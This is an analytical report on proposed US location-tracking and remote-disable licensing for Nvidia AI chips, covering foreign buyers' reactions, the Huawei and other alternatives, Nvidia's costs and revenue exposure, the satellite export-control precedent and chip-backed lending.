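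The governments have not published the full terms. The public descriptions mention no right to disable delivered chips, and BIS's ordinary power to suspend an export licence affects only chips that have not yet shipped. But the Emirates reportedly hoped to import as many as 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the first approval for G42 covered only about 7% of that. The Emirati government therefore has good reason to keep to the terms, because it still needs approval for the rest.

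Washington can withdraw computing power more directly where American firms run the data centres. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres at a planned campus in Abu Dhabi. If the Treasury sanctioned a customer there, the operator would have to stop serving it, with or without a lock on the chips. Gulf buyers therefore already accept some risk of being cut off, but they might not accept an operating licence on chips they own, which would expose their whole fleet to that risk.

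### Southeast Asia

The November 2026 licence requirement tested how governments react when the United States tightens terms on friendly buyers. Malaysia and Singapore mostly cooperated.

Within two days of the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US chip rules. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117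 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer.

Investors were less calm, and several Malaysian data-centre stocks dropped on 17 November. Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The US rule affects new chips and some new uses of old ones. A rule that could disable chips already being rented out would presumably worry investors more.

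On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit to this cooperation. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepts an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but refuses any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign firms from investing and producing for their own markets. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he would not give up Chinese investment to please Washington. He was discussing chips made in Malaysia, but the same reasoning applies to those its data centres import.

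Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the government could facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, also reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips were used there. A revocation order for Singapore based on billing addresses could therefore disable many chips in other countries, while one based on the chips' location would disable few. Singapore and the United States have since agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore.

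Nvidia announced its compulsory location software for foreign neoclouds only on 30 November, and most public reactions concern the licences. Early signs suggest that few in the region will refuse the software. Singapore has invited checks, and one server company with a hub in Malaysia is already willing to use the tool. Even before the new rule, Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centres and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A national register would let Malaysia answer American questions without having to accept Nvidia's data as conclusive. However, these are all reactions to monitoring, and buyers could respond quite differently to a mechanism that could lock their chips.

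### Brazil and India

Brazil has gone furthest towards using both American and Chinese suppliers. In August 2026 its government announced a R$2.5 billion AI plan, with R$1 billion for a supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN*, 2026). A Reuters report in La República, *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026), describes the projects as divided between China and the United States.

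Under the November rule, Brazil's government needs a US licence to buy the supercomputer, even though it would own the machine and use it for research. According to Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026), the wording of the R$959 million tender leaves Nvidia and AMD as the only realistic suppliers. The French company Bull could build the machine, but it would use chips designed in the United States, so the licence requirement would still apply. A consultant told Folha that the White House would probably approve the sale but demand concessions. Brazilian officials objected that it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler.

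Delays to the supercomputer began before the rule. The foundation handling the purchase suspended the tender on 29 October to revise the technical specifications, and the choice of supplier will probably slip to 2027, according to Queiroz's *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (2026).

Serpro, the Brazilian government's data-processing company, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it in federal infrastructure, as Machado da Costa (2026) reported on 3 December in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. Brazil's partnership with Huawei predates the rule, although the timing of the negotiations suggests a reaction to it. Huawei also offered to transfer technology, and Chinese cloud companies in Brazil charge about 40% less than American ones, according to Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil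 com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026), so Brazil might well have bought some Chinese equipment even if it had trusted Washington completely.

Using both suppliers could also make it harder for Brazil to keep the American one. BIS will consider how well Brazil cooperates with US enforcement, and an academic quoted by Folha expects Brazil to have to explain its Huawei contract before it gets the supercomputer.

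India has reasons to distrust American suppliers but fewer alternatives to them. Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy in 2025 showed Indian companies how quickly an American supplier could cut them off. But India has kept Chinese suppliers largely out of its 5G networks for security reasons, and Huawei would struggle to win a government AI contract there. India's subsidised public pool of more than 38,000 AI chips consists mainly of American designs. The November rule did not add India to the countries that need licences, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The government wants an Indian-designed AI chip, but that will take years.

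### Huawei's bid in Egypt

A buyer can gain from a rival offer even if it never accepts it, as Egypt's case shows. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months, using 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips. Of these, 1,408 would be Ascend 950s for training models, and the other 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, would be for running them (Adeli, 2026, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*). The US State Department quickly began assembling a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*).

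AFP reported on 9 September that Egypt planned a $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia (*Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão*, Estado de Minas, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited Cairo the week before. Later that month, Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). The memorandum would not be an order for chips, and neither step rules out a smaller contract for Huawei.

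The size of Huawei's offer makes the American response more striking. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's published specifications give much the same answer. An Ascend 950 has a peak speed of about 8,000 on the US government's TPP scale, against about 36,000 for Nvidia's B200:

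2,008 × 8,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 446 B200s

The US government went to some trouble over a contract for chips with less combined computing power than 450 B200s, presumably because it would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres. Huawei had spent more than a year trying to win data centre customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within about a day.

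### What a buyer could get from Huawei

The operator in Malaysia or Indonesia would need about 40,000 Ascend 950s to replace 20,000 H100s at the same peak speed. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Production has probably grown since, but the operator would be competing for Huawei's chips with Chinese companies that can't freely buy Nvidia's.

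Even in China, Huawei has not yet matched the largest sites that use American chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by linking more of them together. Because this takes more power, it suits a buyer with cheap electricity, such as a Gulf state, better than one that already struggles to connect data centres to the grid.

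Software is improving faster. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes work. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. By December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei has caught up in training. But a ministry that only wants to run an open Chinese model could now use DeepSeek's published code for Ascend. Switching is harder for a company that rents chips to the public, because its customers expect CUDA.

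Buying from Huawei still carries American legal risk, since BIS has warned that using certain Ascend chips could break US export law. An operator that added Huawei chips to its Nvidia fleet could have a harder time getting its next export licence.

#### A different issuing state

A Chinese chip would protect its owner from an American refusal to renew an operating licence, but the Chinese government has power over Huawei just as Washington has over Nvidia. No Huawei Ascend chip is known to contain an operating-licence lock, though foreign buyers have to take much of this on trust, as they do with Nvidia's chips.

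China has also cut off supplies in political disputes. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world ran short of parts. That ban affected only new supply. A closer precedent for post-sale revocation came in November 2024, when solar inverters already installed in the United States and some other countries reportedly stopped working and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. Their manufacturer, the private Chinese company Deye, had region-locked them, seemingly because of a commercial dispute over who could sell them.

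Which supplier is safer therefore depends on which country the buyer expects to have a dispute with. A government moving closer to China has more to fear from Washington and would reduce its risk by buying Chinese chips. A country that has a maritime dispute with China, such as the Philippines or Vietnam, could easily increase its risk by buying them.

A buyer could also split its fleet evenly between two suppliers. If each supplier's chips carried an independent 3% chance of revocation each year, the expected loss would be the same as with one supplier, but the chance of losing the whole fleet in a given year would fall from 3% to 0.09%. The chance of losing at least half would rise from 3% to 5.9%. In practice the risks are not independent, because a country that sides with one power in a crisis is more likely to lose the other's chips. A split fleet would then almost guarantee that some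 chips kept running. It would also require two sets of software and engineers, which a ministry may find worthwhile even if a cloud company does not.

### Other designers and rented computing

Other American designers, such as AMD and Google, must obey the same sanctions as Nvidia, so switching to one of them would not reduce a buyer's exposure to American law. A buyer might still prefer one of them if only Nvidia adopted a lock.

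South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI offer a partial alternative. Factories in Taiwan or South Korea make their chips with American equipment, so BIS could restrict further supply. But a Korean key holder would not be a US person, so a Treasury blocking order would not automatically stop it from renewing a licence. Washington would have to threaten it with sanctions or persuade the Korean government. For now, these companies sell too few chips and offer too little software to replace a large Nvidia fleet.

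| Option | Who could cut the buyer off | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD or Google chips | The US government | Same legal exposure as Nvidia |
| Korean-designed chips | The Korean government, or the US for new supply | Small volumes and limited software |
| Huawei chips | The Chinese government | Slower chips, scarce supply and possible US penalties |
| American cloud | The cloud company, under US law | Access can end the same day |
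| Chinese cloud | The cloud company, under Chinese law | US rules limit its access to the best chips |

Renting reduces the money at risk. If the operator had rented its 20,000 chips and paid a month in advance, losing access would cost it about $13 million in prepaid rent, assuming the rent equalled the chips' straight-line monthly cost. If it owned the chips and they stopped for good after two years, it would lose $480 million. But a rental service could end within hours, while an operating licence might leave 30 days. Renting therefore suits a company that can move its work elsewhere, but not a government that needs its computing power during a crisis.

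### Allied suppliers

The United States could introduce operating licences on Nvidia's chips without formal consent from any ally. A firmware lock would require only Nvidia's cooperation. A hardware lock would also involve TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan and might have to help install each chip's secret identity, but TSMC builds what its customers design. SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that supply much of the high-speed memory for AI chips, would not have to change anything.

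Allied consent would matter more if Washington wanted the lock on other countries' chips too, so that buyers couldn't avoid it by switching to a Korean or European design. Washington could try to impose the rule through its jurisdiction over American manufacturing tools, or negotiate. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to make the controls effective. The Dutch limits on machines made by ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography equipment, took effect in September 2023, nearly a year later.

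Allied firms have limited room to refuse US controls. ASML's machines contain American components, and the Korean memory makers need American equipment for their factories in China. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the memory makers' standing permission to bring in that equipment, then gave them annual approvals for 2026. The factories can keep running, but their owners must now seek permission each year to supply them.

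Allied firms already seem to have one remote shutdown arrangement. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC would probably want the machines stopped in that case, to keep them from the invader. An operator in Malaysia whose chips were shut down because of American sanctions would not have agreed to it in any comparable sense.

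TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would also lose business if customers moved to Huawei, because American controls already stop them from supplying Huawei with their best products. In return for supporting a wider scheme, their governments could reasonably ask for a share of control, such as a signing key that would let them renew licences without American agreement.

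## Effects on chipmakers' sales, costs and standing

Location checks would probably cost Nvidia little and could win it sales. A lock that let a government switch chips off would be worse for the company, because it might have to lower its prices for many foreign buyers to sell to a few that regulators would otherwise block. Neither would change its revenue much while customers want more chips than it can supply.

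### Lost orders, price cuts and claims

A buyer that distrusts a lockable chip can buy elsewhere or ask for a discount. Losing an order saves Nvidia the cost of making the chips, but a discount comes entirely out of profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is about 75%. If Nvidia gave the operator in Malaysia or Indonesia 9% off to cover a 3% yearly risk of revocation, it would lose 12% of its gross profit on the sale.

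Running the system would cost much less. IAPS estimated that worldwide location checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year. A licensing service would need better security and round-the-clock staff, but even if it cost $500 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Nvidia's annualized revenue, based on the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter ending 25 October 2026.

Claims from customers are harder to estimate. The operator's chips cost about $22 each per day of use, so a licensing fault that stopped a million such chips for two days would cost their owners $44 million, not counting lost profit. If Nvidia lost every copy of its signing key, a million new chips worth $40 billion could stop working permanently. Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities at the end of July (Nvidia 2026). Its contracts could cap the damages, though large customers would surely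 bargain over the cap if the chips had a lock.

In the same quarterly report, Nvidia warned investors that the US government might require tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable GPUs. It said these could create vulnerabilities, expose the company to liability and reduce demand. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such warnings, so this one is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. But Nvidia also reported that draft bills had already hurt its business, citing the Chinese government's questions about the H20.

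### What Nvidia sells, and where

Nvidia's accounts show how much its Chinese business has shrunk. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of the company's annual report, and the half-year figures come from the August filing.

| Period | Total revenue | From customers headquartered in China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
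| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

These figures assign revenue to the country where Nvidia's direct customer has its headquarters. That customer is often a server maker, and the chips may end up elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2026, American customers accounted for 62% of revenue, Taiwanese customers for 28%, Chinese customers for 8% and all others for just over 1%. The operator's purchase would probably appear under Taiwan or the United States, depending on who built its servers, so nobody can work out Nvidia's exposure to Southeast Asia, Europe or the Gulf from these accounts.

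Nvidia used to sort revenue by billing address. On that basis, Bullfincher lists $17.1 billion for China and $23.7 billion for Singapore in the year to January 2025. On the new basis, revenue from China is $25.0 billion for the same year, and Singapore is part of an "other" group that totals $4.4 billion.

Even Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers overstates what a lock would put at risk in China. Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from those customers in the quarter to July, but less than $0.9 billion of that came from data-centre chips of the H200's generation shipped to China, which made up under 1% of its total data-centre revenue. Some of the rest came from gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still sell there freely. Sales of the data-centre chips rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them by 17 November. Its latest forecast assumes no revenue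 from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Distrust of a new lock could therefore do little further damage to Nvidia's data-centre business in China.

#### The H20 write-down

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 left Nvidia with chips designed for China that it could no longer sell there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, equal to about 10% of that quarter's revenue. The US government started granting licences in August, but the Chinese government restricted the sales and Nvidia still couldn't sell its stock. Nvidia later took another $0.4 billion charge on the H200. It also had to absorb a 25% tariff on the H200s it shipped, because they had to enter the United States for inspection first.

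Nvidia could end up with unsold stock in the same way if it made a separate lockable model for certain countries and buyers there turned it down. Putting the lock in every chip would avoid this, because Nvidia could sell the chips anywhere, but American customers would then have to accept the lock too.

### A break-even test

For the chipmaker, a control pays for itself if the profit on newly permitted sales exceeds the profit it loses to distrust:

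new sales needed = (m × lost orders + price cut × remaining sales + running cost) ÷ m

where m is the gross margin, here 75%. Suppose Nvidia sells $50 billion of chips a year to foreign buyers who would come under the control. The price cuts in the table match the operator's expected losses at yearly revocation risks of 1%, 3% and 10%. The lost orders are guesses, and the table leaves out running costs.

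| Control | Orders lost | Price cut | Profit lost | New sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | 2% | None | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Lock, 1% yearly risk | 5% | 3% | $3.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Lock, 3% yearly risk | 10% | 9% | $7.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Lock, 10% yearly risk | 25% | 26% | $19.1 billion | $25.5 billion |

At a 3% risk, Nvidia would need new sales equal to 13 times the operator's purchase, even if it received the whole price of each sale. Price cuts account for about half the lost profit. If Nvidia could charge existing buyers full price because they had no good alternative, the new sales needed would fall to $5 billion.

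The new sales would have to come mostly from outside China. The US government licensed the H20 and H200 without a lock, and the Chinese government still held up the sales, so offering the US more control would not reopen that market. Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia are better candidates, but only if BIS would otherwise refuse to license those sales.

The test also assumes that Nvidia has chips to spare, but in August it reported supply constraints. If Nvidia can sell every chip it gets, the chips from an order that Indonesia cancels go to another buyer, and a newly approved buyer in Malaysia only gets chips that another customer would have bought, so both sides of the test are close to zero. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, secwatch.observer also reports, so supply may well catch up before hardware locks could become common in the 2030s.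 By then, the profit at stake would be much larger and buyers would have more alternatives.

### The industry's objections and its critics

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

"Untested" was an exaggeration, since developers had already demonstrated timing checks on the H100. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported as early as May 2025 that Google tracked the location of its own AI chips across its data centres. Checking chips that belong to thousands of other companies is harder because some of those companies are dishonest.

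Trade associations have also argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. A gradual rollout would resolve most of the trade associations' objection, and Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use its location software could serve as that rollout.

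The security objections are stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American and allied governments use the same chips, so an attacker who broke into a tracking system could learn where their most sensitive computers are. Flaws would also remain in older chips after being fixed in newer ones. Extra components would use power and slow the chips slightly. CSIS notes that the 2025 bill directed Commerce to ensure the mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses, but calls this a safeguard "in theory".

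These risks depend heavily on the mechanism. An attacker who breached a location database would learn where chips are, but one who breached a licensing system could shut down machines at hospitals and banks. On-site inspections, which the act would also allow, would add nothing to the chip for an attacker to exploit.

#### Foster's account

On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an account of Nvidia's private position from Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors. He said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

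Foster wants the act to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account fits what Nvidia has done since, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the company had already called software location checks "technically feasible to develop". The trade body's "potentially infeasible" and Nvidia's "of course" can both be honest if the trade body meant every exporter and Nvidia meant only itself. Even so, lawmakers who heard only the public version would have got a misleading impression of what the largest chipmaker could do.

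Foster's account concerns location tracking, so it doesn't show that Nvidia thinks a secure lock is feasible. But Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. These would be checked before a chip could connect. If the bill passed, the lock half of the break-even table would apply to Nvidia's sales.

### How Nvidia's position moved

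In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons, too much to carry in a backpack. The Senate Banking Committee quoted these remarks in a letter to Commerce after prosecutors charged the three people connected with Super Micro. Smugglers can move systems that heavy through freight companies, which the defendants in that case allegedly used.

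Later in 2025, Nvidia built location software as an optional update and demonstrated it privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. This let the company respond to lawmakers without requiring customers to install anything.

Keeping the software optional became riskier for Nvidia after the Super Micro charges. Tom's Hardware reported in *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* that senators of both parties had asked the Commerce Department to suspend export licences for Nvidia's chips to China and to intermediaries that might pass them on. Nvidia had to weigh the cost of verification against the possible loss of sales to whole countries.

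On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and into whether anyone had broken export rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Nvidia announced Huang's resignation four days later. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the shares fell 12% to 14% at the opening and were down about 4% by midday.

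At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its location software. Besides a chief compliance officer, it created posts for a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security.

Nvidia told regulators on 4 December that it would file its latest quarterly report late, partly because of Huang's testimony (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*). It had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough to let significant errors into its accounts. It admitted that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Nvidia also withdrew its earlier assurances about those controls, including the ones in the August report, but did not withdraw the revenue figures. Second Order by TKN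 adds that the company is re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, where customers account for 28% of its revenue.

Nvidia has not changed its position on disabling chips. Accepting location checks helps protect its export licences and reassures Congress, and loses it few sales. A lock that disables chips would give Washington more than most lawmakers are asking for and would alarm buyers who have so far tolerated tracking.

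### What happened to American satellites

The chip industry warns that controls will permanently drive buyers to foreign competitors. American satellite makers had a similar experience after Congress put commercial communications satellites under the arms export rules in March 1999. Lawmakers acted because two American manufacturers had helped investigate failed Chinese launches and might have helped China improve its missiles in the process.

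Foreign customers then needed State Department approval for purchases, technical discussions and sometimes repairs. The rules also covered American parts in satellites built elsewhere. A French-led manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, responded by advertising satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007.

*The Economist* reported in 2008 that the American share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from 83% before the change to 50%. Another widely quoted industry figure, for satellite exports, puts the American share at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. Part of that fall may have come before the rules, since 1995 was four years before they took effect.

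The rules were only one cause of the decline. Telecoms companies cut their orders after the dot-com crash, so a few contracts could swing market shares sharply. European manufacturers had also become more competitive, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper until about 2002. According to a later Commerce Department survey, export controls lost American space companies roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, which is too little to explain the whole decline.

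Congress let the President relax the rules in January 2013, and most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in late 2014, more than fifteen years after leaving it. Exports to China remained banned. American manufacturers have since recovered considerably, but SpaceX builds thousands of satellites for its own network, so the recovery is poor evidence of what the reform achieved.

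The satellite case partly supports the industry's warning. Controls can help a foreign competitor that already has a good product, and Congress may take many years to correct them. Nvidia's customers would probably leave more slowly, because they don't yet have an alternative comparable to the European satellite makers. But the arms rules mostly made satellites harder to buy, while a lock would leave chip owners at risk for as long as they used the chips. A competitor could advertise "lock-free" chips much as Thales advertised its satellites.

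### Loans secured on chips

Many neoclouds borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them, so their resale value matters to the lender.

Suppose a bank lends the operator $600 million against its $800 million fleet of chips, which would sell for $480 million after a year. If the operator then went bankrupt for ordinary reasons, the bank would lose $120 million. With a 5% yearly chance of bankruptcy, the bank's expected loss would be $6 million.

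A 3% yearly risk of revocation would add the $18 million already calculated for a loan of this size, raising the bank's total expected loss to $24 million. Revocation would be the less likely event, but it would add this much because it would destroy the collateral just when the bank needed it.

The bank could avoid most of this loss if the key holder had promised to issue operating licences to an approved new owner. The bank could then sell the chips for $480 million even after a revocation, and the total expected loss would fall to $9.6 million. The promise would work best if the US sanctions targeted only the operator. If they covered all of Malaysia, the bank would need permission to ship the chips abroad. An American bank might also need the Treasury's approval to seize or sell a sanctioned company's property.

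A lock could even help lenders if they could ask the key holder to stop a defaulting borrower's chips, because they would have less reason to fear that the borrower would hide them. Some American car lenders fit devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments. Aircraft leasing companies might have welcomed a similar device in 2022, when Russia kept more than 400 of their planes, worth about $10 billion.

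Nvidia has started to share the risks of this lending. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and said it might guarantee part of the resale value of the equipment in some projects. If a government ordered Nvidia to disable chips covered by such a guarantee, Nvidia could have to compensate the lender.
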